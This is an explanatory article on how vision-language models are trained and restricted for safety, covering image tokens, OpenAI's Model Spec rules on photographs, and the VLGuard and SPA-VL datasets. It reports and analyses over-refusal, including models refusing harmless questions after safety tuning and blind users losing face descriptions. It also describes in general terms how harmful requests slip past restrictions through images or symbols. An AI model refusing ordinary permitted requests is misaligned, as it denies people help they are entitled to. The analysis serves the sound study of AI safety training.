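# How vision-language models are trained to be helpful and harmless, and where their restrictions fail

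## How a vision-language model works and is trained to behave

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. A user can photograph a rash, a circuit board or a page of a lease and ask about it. OpenAI added this ability to ChatGPT in 2023, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also have it. Several companies and research groups publish vision-language models that anyone can download. Developers train these models to be helpful. They also restrict most of them, through training or safeguards around the model, to keep them from giving harmful answers.

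Both efforts began with text. Developers usually added vision later to a language model that already worked, so how images enter the model affects what its restrictions can catch.

### From pixels to image tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to calculate which token should come next. A photograph contains no tokens, so a vision-language model needs extra parts to convert it into tokens.

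*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model whose simple design many later models share. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, scales each picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches. An encoder, a separate neural network that OpenAI had earlier trained to match pictures with captions, turns each patch into a vector that describes what is there. A projector then converts each vector into one of the size that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called image tokens, and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) also gives a count of 576 for this model. The language model takes in the image tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence, and computes its answer from the whole sequence.

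The projector can be very simple. In the first LLaVA, it was a single matrix that multiplied each patch vector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on LLaVA-1.5, reports better results with a two-layer network.

The number of tokens need not equal the number of patches. Google's Gemma 3 takes a larger picture, 896 pixels square, cuts it into 4,096 patches, and averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges every block of two by two patch vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Developers merge patches to save computation, but merging loses detail. The language model, and any restriction inside it, can respond to small print in the corner of a photograph only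 if the merging preserves it.

The projector does something roughly like translating a picture into words, and a language model can use the resulting image tokens without any change to its own weights. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to a ready-made encoder and trained only a projector of 50 million parameters between the two. The combination scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions about images, and 42.3% when they withheld the images. The text of many questions evidently reveals a good deal about the answer.

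They then measured how closely the image tokens resemble the text tokens, using the cosine between the average image token and the average text token. The cosine is near 0 when two vectors have nothing in common and 1 when they point the same way. It was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by the twelfth layer and 0.91 by the seventy-seventh of the model's 78. Yet a simple classifier could separate an object from its background almost perfectly using the projector's output alone, so the image's concepts are already present at the input, in a form that comes to resemble text only as it passes through the model. These measurements come from one model with an unusually small trained part, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model will treat a picture of something harmful the way it has learned to treat a sentence about it.

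### Vision added later or present from the start

LLaVA and Qwen3-VL both attach an encoder to an already trained language model. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's team first trained only the projector, which it calls the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on roughly two trillion more. Other developers mix pictures and text from the beginning, so the language model is never trained on text alone. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) counts Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemini among these models and describes the field as shifting toward this approach, while *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) still places most vision-language models in the group that attaches an encoder to a trained language model.

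Attaching a vision encoder to a trained language model is usually called "late fusion", and training on images and text together from the start is usually called "early fusion", but papers don't use these terms consistently. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies LLaVA as early fusion because its image tokens enter before the language model's first layer, and reserves "native fusion" for models trained on both images and text from scratch.

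In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained some models on mixed images and text from the start and added images late to others. They used a fixed amount of data and compared how well the models predicted held-out text and captions. Mixing from the start preserved the model's command of text. Adding images late damaged it but gave better predictions on captions. The caption advantage shrank as models grew, roughly with the square root of their size, while the damage to text did not shrink. The largest model had 3.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the big commercial ones, so the conclusion that large models should mix from the start rests on extrapolation. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) also notes that early mixing needs much more image-text data and can make the first part of training unstable.

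In a side result, Liew and colleagues estimated that a token of ordinary text was worth about 1.3% of a caption token for learning to predict captions, so training on more text taught the model almost nothing about captions. This finding concerns prediction rather than safety, but the order of training matters for safety too. When a developer adds vision late, the language model may have learned what to refuse before it received any pictures.

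### The stages of training

In principle, training has four steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and, later, of pictures with text. Visual instruction tuning then trains it on questions about images paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing a document. Safety fine-tuning adds examples of how to answer harmful and sensitive requests, some of which call for a refusal. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better.

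The data for the second step can come from a model that never sees the images. Liu and colleagues had few conversations about images, so they gave GPT-4 captions and object coordinates as text and had it write dialogue as though it could see the scene. This produced 158,000 examples, made up of conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that call for reasoning. They designed none of these to teach refusal, and such tuning can weaken the refusals a language model has already learned.

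In practice, training doesn't divide neatly into the four steps. The ZAYA1 report lists the usual order as encoder training, projector training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with no separate step for safety. Developers tend to combine safety training with another step. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the last of three steps in training Qwen-VL, an early Alibaba model, was devoted to both instruction following and safety.

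*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model that handles text, images, video and sound, gives unusually exact figures for its training data. The first stage that trained the model on all four at once used 30.5 million examples, of which 14,000 were text safety examples and 9,000 were image safety examples, together fewer than one in a thousand. A later stage added 45,000 safety examples among about 6 million. Preference training followed, using pairs of answers that NVIDIA marked right or wrong by outcome, so it taught the model to be correct about pictures rather than careful with them. The next image stage covered charts, mathematics, puzzles, visual questions and clicking on the right part of a screen. These proportions show that most of the effort went into abilities other than safety, although a small number of safety examples has more effect than one might expect, because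 the model can already write and only has to learn when to decline.

### Two goals and two errors

The phrase "helpful and harmless" comes from work on text assistants. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and the following year they trained one on human judgements about which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful. They found that the two kinds of judgement conflicted, since an assistant that declines every request avoids harm but isn't useful.

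Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most when both depend on the same fact. Suppose someone photographs two medicine bottles and asks how many tablets would be dangerous. A parent whose child has been in the cupboard needs to know at once, but a person in despair could use the number to plan an overdose, and the model receives the same photo and question from both. It might tell the user to ring a poison line now, explain which symptoms are urgent, and leave out the figure. An answer like this, which gives the harmless part of the help and withholds the rest, is called a safe completion. It will sometimes be the best choice available, but it still gives the parent less than they asked for.

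If we set such middle answers aside, a model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The table gives invented results for four models that each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

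| Model | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cautious | 5 | 30 | 165 |
| Permissive | 20 | 4 | 176 |

A model that refuses every request has a harmful-answer rate of zero, so a test made up only of harmful requests would rank it above any model that used some judgement and made one mistake. Its failure shows up only when the test also measures how often it refuses harmless requests. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the cautious model, which looks four times as safe as the permissive one when the harmless requests it refused aren't counted.

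The last column is not a fair way to choose between them either, because it counts both errors as equally bad and both kinds of request as equally common. Most people who send a picture want something ordinary. If one request in a thousand is harmful (also an invented figure), then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. The cautious model gives 5 harmful answers and refuses 29,970 harmless requests, while the permissive one gives 20 harmful answers and refuses 3,996. Preventing 15 harmful answers is surely not worth turning away about 26,000 more people if the answers concern rude jokes, but it quite possibly is if they concern weapons that could kill thousands. A developer therefore has reason to accept different error rates for different subjects, which a single safety score does not show.

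### Where a restriction can sit

Counting either error requires first deciding which requests are harmful. Developers do this in a written policy, which sets out what the model may answer, what it must refuse and what falls between. The policy affects the model only through the people and programs that use it to write training examples, grade answers and build filters.

Training builds the rules into the model's weights. Developers can start by filtering the training data. The Qwen team, for example, removed categories of web documents that it judged harmful or of low value, though the examples it names are advertisements and clickbait. Safety fine-tuning and preference training come later and shape how the model responds to a request when no other safeguard blocks it.

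A developer can also give instructions at run time, usually in a system message, which is text that the software puts before the conversation. Liu and colleagues already included one in the format on which they trained LLaVA. A business could use a system message to forbid a shopping assistant from commenting on people's bodies in photographs, and could change the wording without retraining the model. But the model receives the instruction as tokens in the same sequence as the user's picture and question, so the instruction works only as well as the model has learned to obey it.

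Filters work outside the model. One can check the picture and the question before the model receives them, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. The filter is often itself a guard model, trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) similarly divide defences into those that act during training and those that act when the model is in use. Their second group also includes defences that adjust the model's internal calculations while it is producing an answer.

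These places differ in who controls them. On its own service, a company can use all of them at once. But when a company releases a model's weights for download, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, whoever runs a copy decides whether it gets a system message or a filter. The download includes only what training put into the weights, and the person running the copy can change even that by training the model further.

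## What developers restrict when a request contains a picture

In training, a harmful answer is one that the developer's policy forbids, so developers have to settle the hard questions in the policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the public version of one such policy. It ranges from general principles to sample conversations, some of which OpenAI marks as compliant and others as violations. Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude, called a constitution.

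### What counts as a harmful answer

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. OpenAI can change a system-level rule, a business that builds on the model can change a developer-level rule, and a user can change a user-level rule. Context can override guidelines, which are the lowest level. For example, a user who wants a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing. The rules against explaining how to build weapons, encouraging self-harm and demeaning people for their race or religion are all root rules. The rule against insulting individuals is only a user-level rule, so the model should comply if a balding professor asks it to make fun of him.

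The policy also sorts content by how firmly the model must withhold it. Only sexual content involving minors is "prohibited", meaning the model must never produce it. "Restricted" content includes detailed instructions for doing harm and people's private information. The model may handle it only when the user has supplied it and wants it translated, summarised or reformatted. "Sensitive" content, such as erotica or gore, is acceptable in medical, historical, artistic or similar contexts.

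OpenAI restricts dangerous knowledge according to the level of detail and the user's intent. The model may say what methamphetamine is, name its chemical components and explain its dangers, but it may not give quantities, temperatures or reaction times, even for an educational purpose. It should give the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius to a user who asks only for that, because it is school geometry, but not to a user who says they want to build the bomb and need to buy enough explosive. The model must not ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. It has to judge from what the user has already provided, which may include a photograph.

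These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concern teenagers, and the August revision also covers false premises and the model's account of its own limits, so the October rules on harmful content are probably close to the current ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the document is better evidence of how the company wants its models to behave than of how they actually behave.

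### Old harms in a new form

OpenAI first had to apply such rules to pictures on a large scale in 2023, when it released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), its published report on the model's safety tests, covers harms that the company already knew from text and some that it didn't.

Illicit advice, self-harm, hate and sexual content belong to the first group. For these, a picture changes how the user makes the request but not which answers are forbidden. In one of the Model Spec's text examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. The model should respond to the user's distress and not say where to buy it. With an image, the worrying detail might be only in the photograph, and the text might be neutral.

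The rule on hate forbids a model to write slurs or argue that a religious group belongs in camps, but allows it to quote propaganda to explain what is wrong with it. The model should therefore answer a student who photographs a wartime poster and asks how it was meant to work.

The exception for content that the user supplies has a large effect on requests that contain pictures. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should produce it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information and that many other tools could reformat it. The exception would seem to cover a photograph of a printed directory too, but not a photograph of a stranger, because the stranger's name isn't in the picture and the model would have to supply it.

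Some answers do harm by being wrong. Doctors who tested GPT-4V found that it could confuse left and right on medical scans, which show the patient as if facing the viewer. It recognised some poisonous mushrooms, but not reliably. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function. Two years later, OpenAI's Model Spec set a less strict default, which lets the model give medical information but not a definite diagnosis, and tells it to recommend a professional where appropriate. This is a developer-level rule, so a company that makes hospital software could change it.

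A model may also have to speak without being asked because of what it sees. If a user is streaming video while standing under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, OpenAI wants the model to interrupt with a warning. If the user steps away from a lit stove, the model should stay quiet until the pan begins to smoke. Under such a rule, silence can be an error, and a count of harmful answers and refusals would not include it.

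### What pictures add

Photographs often show people who aren't part of the conversation. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI gave it to more than a thousand testers for three months and sampled their prompts. One in five asked for a general explanation or description of an image, and typical questions included "who is this?" OpenAI decided the model should refuse three types of request about people.

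The first type of request asks the model to name a person in a photograph or to say whether two photographs show the same person. OpenAI tested such requests with pictures of celebrities, members of Congress, and its own employees, who represented people without a public profile. After training, the model refused more than 98% of the requests.

*OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, an article in The Decoder based on New York Times reporting, says that GPT-4 could recognise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because its training data contained many pictures of him. It could not recognise people who rarely appear online, though specialised services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes can. This limited the danger to privacy, because the people GPT-4 could most easily name were already well known. But the model could also misidentify people, which can harm anyone, whether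 or not they are well known.

The second type is requests for sensitive traits, such as age or race. OpenAI found that the model recognised race, gender and age with similar accuracy across groups. It restricted most of these requests anyway, reasoning that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal consequences. That seems right, because a camera system that sorts people by race would be objectionable even if it were equally accurate for every race.

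The third type asks for what OpenAI calls an ungrounded inference, a conclusion that the picture and the text don't justify. Examples include asking which of the people in a photograph is more dangerous, or what job a woman has. If the picture doesn't contain the evidence, any answer has to come from associations in the training data, many of which are stereotypes. When testers asked an early version of the model to advise a woman in a photograph, it talked about her weight.

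Whether a trait is classed as sensitive or as an ungrounded inference depends on what the input can show. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) makes this explicit for a model that listens to speech. It defines an inference about a speaker as ungrounded if the audio alone could not settle it, and a trait as sensitive if the audio plausibly could. OpenAI had listed race as a sensitive trait in photographs a year earlier, but the card classes it as an ungrounded inference when the input is a voice. The treatment also changed, as the table shows.

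| What the user asks | Photograph (GPT-4V, 2023) | Voice (GPT-4o, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | Refuse | Refuse, unless the words themselves identify the speaker or are a famous quotation |
| A trait the input may reveal | Refuse in most cases (age, race) | Give a hedged answer (accent, nationality) |
| A judgement the input cannot support | Refuse (dangerousness, personality) | Refuse (intelligence, religion) |

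A hedged answer begins with a phrase like "based on the audio" and is limited to what the audio supports. Training raised the share of correct responses to the trait and inference questions about voices from 60% to 84%, leaving about one in six wrong.

GPT-4V could also often identify the city in a photograph, though generally not a more exact location. This ability can help someone sort holiday pictures, but it can also help someone find a person in hiding. The model could also solve some CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI measured both abilities as potential risks, but neither is on its list of requests about people that the model refuses.

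The 2025 Model Spec more generally prohibits the model from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. What counts as private depends on the context. For example, the model may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. A separate fairness rule requires the model to ignore irrelevant personal details when it helps someone make a decision, so it must give the same geometry proof the same mark whether "Mike" or "Maria" wrote it. The model may still discuss differences between groups, such as published exam results by ethnicity.

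For a photograph of a job applicant, the fairness rule clearly forbids ranking her by her apparent race, but it doesn't by itself forbid mentioning that she looks about forty. The 2023 restriction on sensitive traits was broader because it covered describing those traits as well as using them.

Companies set different restrictions from the start. According to The Decoder, Google's chatbot Bard refused to discuss pictures of people and deleted them, while Google's visual search tool, Lens, correctly identified Altman. Microsoft's Bing Chat said it would blur a face for privacy, then suggested other websites where the user could look the person up. Both chatbots have since changed their names and underlying models, so these examples don't show how they behave now. They do show that restricting one product may do little to protect the person in the picture if the same company gives the answer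 elsewhere or directs the user to it.

### Blind users, famous faces and symbols

The service Be My Eyes describes surroundings to people who are blind or have low vision. In March 2023 it began testing an assistant built on GPT-4V with nearly 200 users. By September, the test had 16,000 users, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. According to The Decoder, OpenAI blurred the faces in users' pictures during the trial, and the assistant stopped describing people.

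Testers objected repeatedly and with feeling. They wanted to know what they and the people they met looked like. Most users could already see this for themselves in a public place or a mirror, but the restriction denied blind users the information they had come for. One tester described what it had meant to hear descriptions of relatives, including some who had died.

OpenAI responded by setting out to let the Be My Eyes product describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped to find a way to allow identification some day. This is a sensible compromise, but blind users still can't use the product to recognise colleagues at a party, as sighted people can on their own.

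Developers could also let blind users ask for names, but a model usually can't verify who is asking. OpenAI raises the same problem for political persuasion. If the model tailored its arguments to users' descriptions of themselves, a user could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. An exception for blind users would need some check outside the conversation, such as a dedicated app. Even then, the person being named would have the same interest in privacy as if a sighted user had asked.

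Accuracy also matters more for blind users, because they may have no way to catch a bad description that a sighted user would notice at a glance. A tester reported that the assistant had confidently listed a dish that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on it for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the road, and let them switch to a human volunteer.

In 2023 OpenAI asked publicly whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing from their images. Turing died in 1954, so refusing to tell a student whose portrait is in her textbook seems to protect no one. But to make an exception for famous people, the model must first recognise the face and then decide whether the person is famous enough. It could misidentify a private person as an actor they resemble. Many people also fall between private and famous, such as a local councillor or someone who once appeared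 in a widely shared video, and OpenAI's tests had a "semi-private" category for such cases.

The rule for voices avoids some of this because it is based on what is said rather than who is speaking. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln whoever was speaking, and to refuse to identify a celebrity who was saying something ordinary. Training improved correct refusals from 83% to 98% and correct answers from 70% to 83%, so the model still refused about one in six of the requests it should have answered. The nearest equivalent for pictures would be to let a model identify someone from a caption, a name badge or a well-known painting, but not from the face. That would help the student if the textbook printed Turing's name under the portrait, but she could then read the name herself.

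Symbols are hard to judge because their meaning depends on who displays them. When shown a Templar Cross, GPT-4V described its medieval history but did not mention that hate groups in the United States have adopted it. Testers also found that the model usually refused to continue when a user named a well-known hate group, but often continued when the group was obscure or appeared only as a symbol. It sometimes wrote verses praising a hateful figure when the user provided a picture but no name.

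A model can't apply a restriction to something it doesn't recognise, so it needs knowledge of current affairs as much as caution. Refusing every picture of the cross wouldn't help, since most people who photograph one are probably visiting a church or a museum. The 2025 rule allows factual discussion of extremism, so the best answer under it would explain both meanings and decline only to write the praise.

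### Refusing, helping in part and completing safely

Suppose a user photographs an insurance form signed by a doctor and asks how to copy the signature onto another form to speed up the claim. The request adapts a text example in the Model Spec.

In the barest form of refusal, the model says only that it can't help. OpenAI marks this as a violation in the text version because the model ignores the user's legitimate goal of getting a claim paid.

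Whether partial help is safe depends on which part of the request the model fulfills. The model might decline to explain how to trace a signature but then describe its slant and the order of its strokes, which sounds responsible but still gives a forger the information they need. OpenAI describes a similar failure, in which the model says it can't help with a bomb and then calculates the volume in case the user was "just asking" about a sphere.

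In a safe completion, the model would decline to help with the signature, but it would point out any empty boxes on the form and explain how to appeal or how to reach the hospital's billing department.

OpenAI used to prefer short refusals. For GPT-4V, it measured "refusal style" and counted a refusal as correct only if it was short. If a user sent a photograph and asked for the person's personality type, OpenAI wanted a one-sentence apology. Further training raised the share of refusals in the correct style from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. By then the model was refusing nearly all such requests, so these figures measure how it refused and are weak evidence of how safe it was.

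In September 2025 OpenAI changed the preferred style in the Model Spec from refusal to safe completion, expecting more helpful and transparent answers. Some long refusals that counted as mistakes in 2023 might well count as good answers now. OpenAI still wants a brief, flat refusal when a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample, because it treats the request as malicious.

Safe completion requires more judgement from the model, and OpenAI's own examples are hard to reconcile. When a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb, the model withholds weapon instructions but offers to explain the general engineering process for remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. Yet it refuses to help a user who wants to build a bomb and asks only for the volume of a sphere. It is hard to see why that formula would be more dangerous than the engineering process.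 OpenAI may want the second refusal to avoid endorsing the plan, a reason it gives elsewhere for refusing harmless information to people with stated bad intentions, but the same reason seems to apply to the first user.

The term has a second meaning in test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines the safe completion rate as the share of responses that the company's policies do not disallow. A curt refusal would normally count, and so would full help with something harmless. The rate therefore doesn't measure whether the model found a useful answer between refusing and fully complying. OpenAI assesses excessive refusals separately.

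Whether a request is safe to complete also depends on the user's age. OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, including on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. The model must not roleplay romance with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. A fifteen-year-old who photographs her lunch and asks how to eat less would presumably get a more careful answer than an adult who sends the same picture and question.

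OpenAI built these limits into Astra's training and tested them in six categories. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six, and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. But the limits work only if the system estimates the user's age correctly. When it gets the age wrong, it denies adults legitimate help or leaves teenagers unprotected. OpenAI had also stopped its model from guessing strangers' ages in photographs, so it is a little odd that the company now guesses its users' ages, although the purpose is clearly different.

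### Whose values the rules express

OpenAI writes the Model Spec and decides what goes into it, but outsiders influence it. More than 100 external testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, looked for failures in GPT-4o. OpenAI says several of its September 2025 changes to the Spec came from public input, gathered through a process called Collective Alignment. After the first edition, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and by late 2025 the company was exploring how to allow erotica for adults. Anthropic has also experimented with training a model on principles drafted with the public.

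Outsiders do not decide these restrictions. Testers mostly find ways a model breaks rules or causes problems, and OpenAI noted in the GPT-4V card that taking part did not mean endorsing the company's policies. The Be My Eyes testers got a rule changed, but only after they had lost the descriptions. In 2023 Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that the company wanted "a two-way conversation with the public" about faces and would accept it if people wanted no such feature.

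The answer may well differ between countries. OpenAI described the newer meaning of the Templar Cross as American, so a user elsewhere might reasonably find the warning irrelevant. On contested moral questions such as euthanasia, OpenAI tells the model to present laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it tells the model to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The company acknowledges that some people will object to neutrality on matters they consider settled.

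The Model Spec also allows local legal requirements to change an answer, but the model must tell the user in each response what type of information it has removed and why, and must mark anything it has added. This matters particularly for pictures, because a user who can't check a photograph against other sources has no reason to suspect anything if the model describes a protest as a street festival. If the model refuses to discuss the photograph, the user at least knows that something is missing. A count of refusals would therefore miss state influence that leads a model to misdescribe a picture rather than refuse to discuss it.

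There is a decent case for letting developers set the rules. They see what people ask, as OpenAI did when it sampled its testers' requests, and they can revise a rule within months. Somebody also has to choose defaults before a model can be trained. OpenAI argues that competition limits overcaution, because a business that restricts its customers too much will lose them to another. It keeps some of its detailed policies private because a precise list of forbidden information can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents publishing the rest as a way for more people to understand AI and help shape it.

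However, a developer's interests are not the same as the public's. OpenAI openly lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and a rule that serves this purpose may be stricter or looser than users would choose. Outsiders cannot check private policies, however good the reasons for them. A single company's choice also affects hundreds of millions of people, many of them in places whose customs its staff don't know well.

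The argument from competition is weakest for the restrictions that pictures made necessary. Competition can correct a rule that harms users, because they can switch to another service, but the stranger in a photograph is not a customer. Competition also works against the stranger's privacy, because someone who wants to identify them will prefer the service most willing to do it. The Model Spec gives authority to OpenAI, then businesses, then users. It gives bystanders none, though its root rules protect them. It is reasonable to let developers decide how a model should discuss a user's own rash or a mediaeval cross, but the case for rules set by law is much stronger for other people's faces. OpenAI named the laws on analysing faces as one reason for its caution in 2023.

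## Training a model on image-text examples of safe answers

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to follow the rules on pictures partly with existing harmful text requests, which it converted to include images. GPT-4 picked out the two most harmful phrases in each request, and OpenAI replaced them with pictures from the web, such as a knife in place of the word "kill". People then reviewed the results and removed poor ones to make sure the requests had kept their meaning. OpenAI also combined the examples with different system messages to make the refusals more robust. For ungrounded inferences, such as guessing a stranger's personality type, it used requests from testers who had looked for failures, and people reviewed these too.

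In OpenAI's internal tests, the trained model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and every request for an ungrounded inference. None of the refusal tests that OpenAI listed measured how often the model also refused harmless requests.

The method probably also works on fewer kinds of requests than the scores suggest. Each illicit-advice example began as a harmful sentence, so a model could handle it by turning the pictures back into words and applying what it had learned from text. This helps when a user hides a dangerous word in a picture, but it helps less with the photograph of two medicine bottles, where the danger depends on who is asking and not on any single word.

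### Supervised safety fine-tuning

OpenAI's method is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies one answer to each request and training makes that answer more probable. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … ]

Here p(token n) is the probability the model assigns to the nth token of the supplied answer, given the picture, the request and the preceding answer tokens. The first token of a refusal adds 2.30 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

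The loss formula is the same whether the supplied answer is a refusal or an ordinary answer, and no term in it represents harm. The model has to learn to distinguish the requests paired with refusals from the others, and any feature that separates them in the training data will lower the loss.

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) built VLGuard, which they describe as the first public dataset of this kind for pictures. Its 2,000 training images come from existing collections of private photographs, hateful memes, dangerous objects and bad advertisements. The 1,023 harmless images each appear twice, once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one, while the 977 harmful images each appear once. GPT-4 wrote the requests and answers, about 3,000 pairs.

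Pairing a harmless picture with both safe and unsafe requests is a good idea, because the model then can't decide whether to refuse from the picture alone. But every harmful picture is paired with an answer that objects to it, so nothing in these examples teaches the model to help a student who photographs a wartime propaganda poster and asks how it was meant to work.

The researchers tried two ways of training on VLGuard. In mixed training, they added it to the ordinary examples on which a model learns to answer questions about images. VLGuard made up 0.3% of the resulting data for LLaVA-1.5. In post-hoc training, they took a finished model and trained it a little more on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, which took less than an hour on two data-centre chips. The table gives results for the version of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The last column covers harmless text questions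 that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

| Training | Harmful requests about harmless pictures answered | Harmful pictures answered | Harmless but alarming questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.5% | 72.6% | 91.2% |
| VLGuard alone | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| Post-hoc, with ordinary examples | 0.9% | 0.2% | 80.8% |
| Mixed | 0.9% | 0.9% | 82.4% |

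Either method nearly eliminated harmful answers on VLGuard's own test and lowered the score on the alarming but harmless questions by about ten points. Leaving out the ordinary examples lowered that score by fifty points. Yet the average score on standard tests of visual question answering hardly changed in that case (61.4 before, 61.6 after). Those tests contain few questions that an overcautious model would refuse, so a developer who checked only them would have missed this drop.

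Zong and colleagues also asked three people to compare answers without knowing which model each came from. For harmless requests, the raters preferred the fine-tuned models' answers between 42% and 55% of the time. With only 30 examples of each kind, these figures are consistent with no change in helpfulness, but the comparison couldn't have detected a small change.

VLGuard's training reduces some models' general ability more than the paper's title suggests. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the post-hoc version to two newer models. On a general test with several images per question, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL fell from 62.9% to 45.8%, while InternVL2.5, another open model, lost only two points. They found that most of the failed answers after VLGuard training began with "I'm sorry". They had no access to the newer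 models' original training data, and part of the loss may come from a poorer match between that data and the new training data.

### Training on pairs of answers

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a good answer but never a bad one. Preference training shows both. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), in 2023. Its loss for one pair of answers is

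loss = −log σ( β × [gain(chosen) − gain(rejected)] )

gain(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

The chosen answer is the one marked as better, and the rejected answer is the other. π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer y, given the picture and the request. π_ref(y) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, saved before this training, assigns to the same answer. The gain is therefore how much more likely the answer has become, on a logarithmic scale, in nats. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how much a given change counts.

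At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both gains are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 nats, making it about 148 times as probable, and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5 nats. The difference between the gains is now 10. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(1) = −log 0.731 = 0.313. The gradient from this pair also shrinks, because it is proportional to 1 − σ, which falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

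The loss depends only on the difference between the gains. It would also be 0.313 if the chosen answer had become 5 nats less likely and the rejected one 15 nats less likely. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid a bad answer without making it more likely to give the good one.

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the largest test of this approach on pictures. Its dataset has 100,788 examples, each with an image, a request, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Google's Gemini wrote three requests about each picture, ranging from a plain question to a more provocative statement, and twelve models supplied the answers. The researchers picked two answers they expected to differ in safety, and GPT-4V chose the better one, considering both harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favoured whichever answer came first.

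An automatic classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers and 42.2% of the rejected ones as unsafe, so at least 46% of the pairs contain two answers rated safe. A model can learn from these pairs which safe answer is more useful. The chosen answers are about a fifth longer than the rejected ones on average, so the data doesn't simply favour curt refusals.

Training LLaVA-1.5 on this data with DPO reduced its rate of unsafe answers on the researchers' test from 44.2% to zero. On MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with related pictures and printed phrases, the rate fell from 20.5% to 0.6%. Training on only 5,000 examples lowered the unsafe rate on the researchers' test to 1.9%, but helpfulness scores kept rising up to 90,000 examples. Training on the same pairs with reinforcement learning, which first teaches a separate reward model to score answers, gave similar results.

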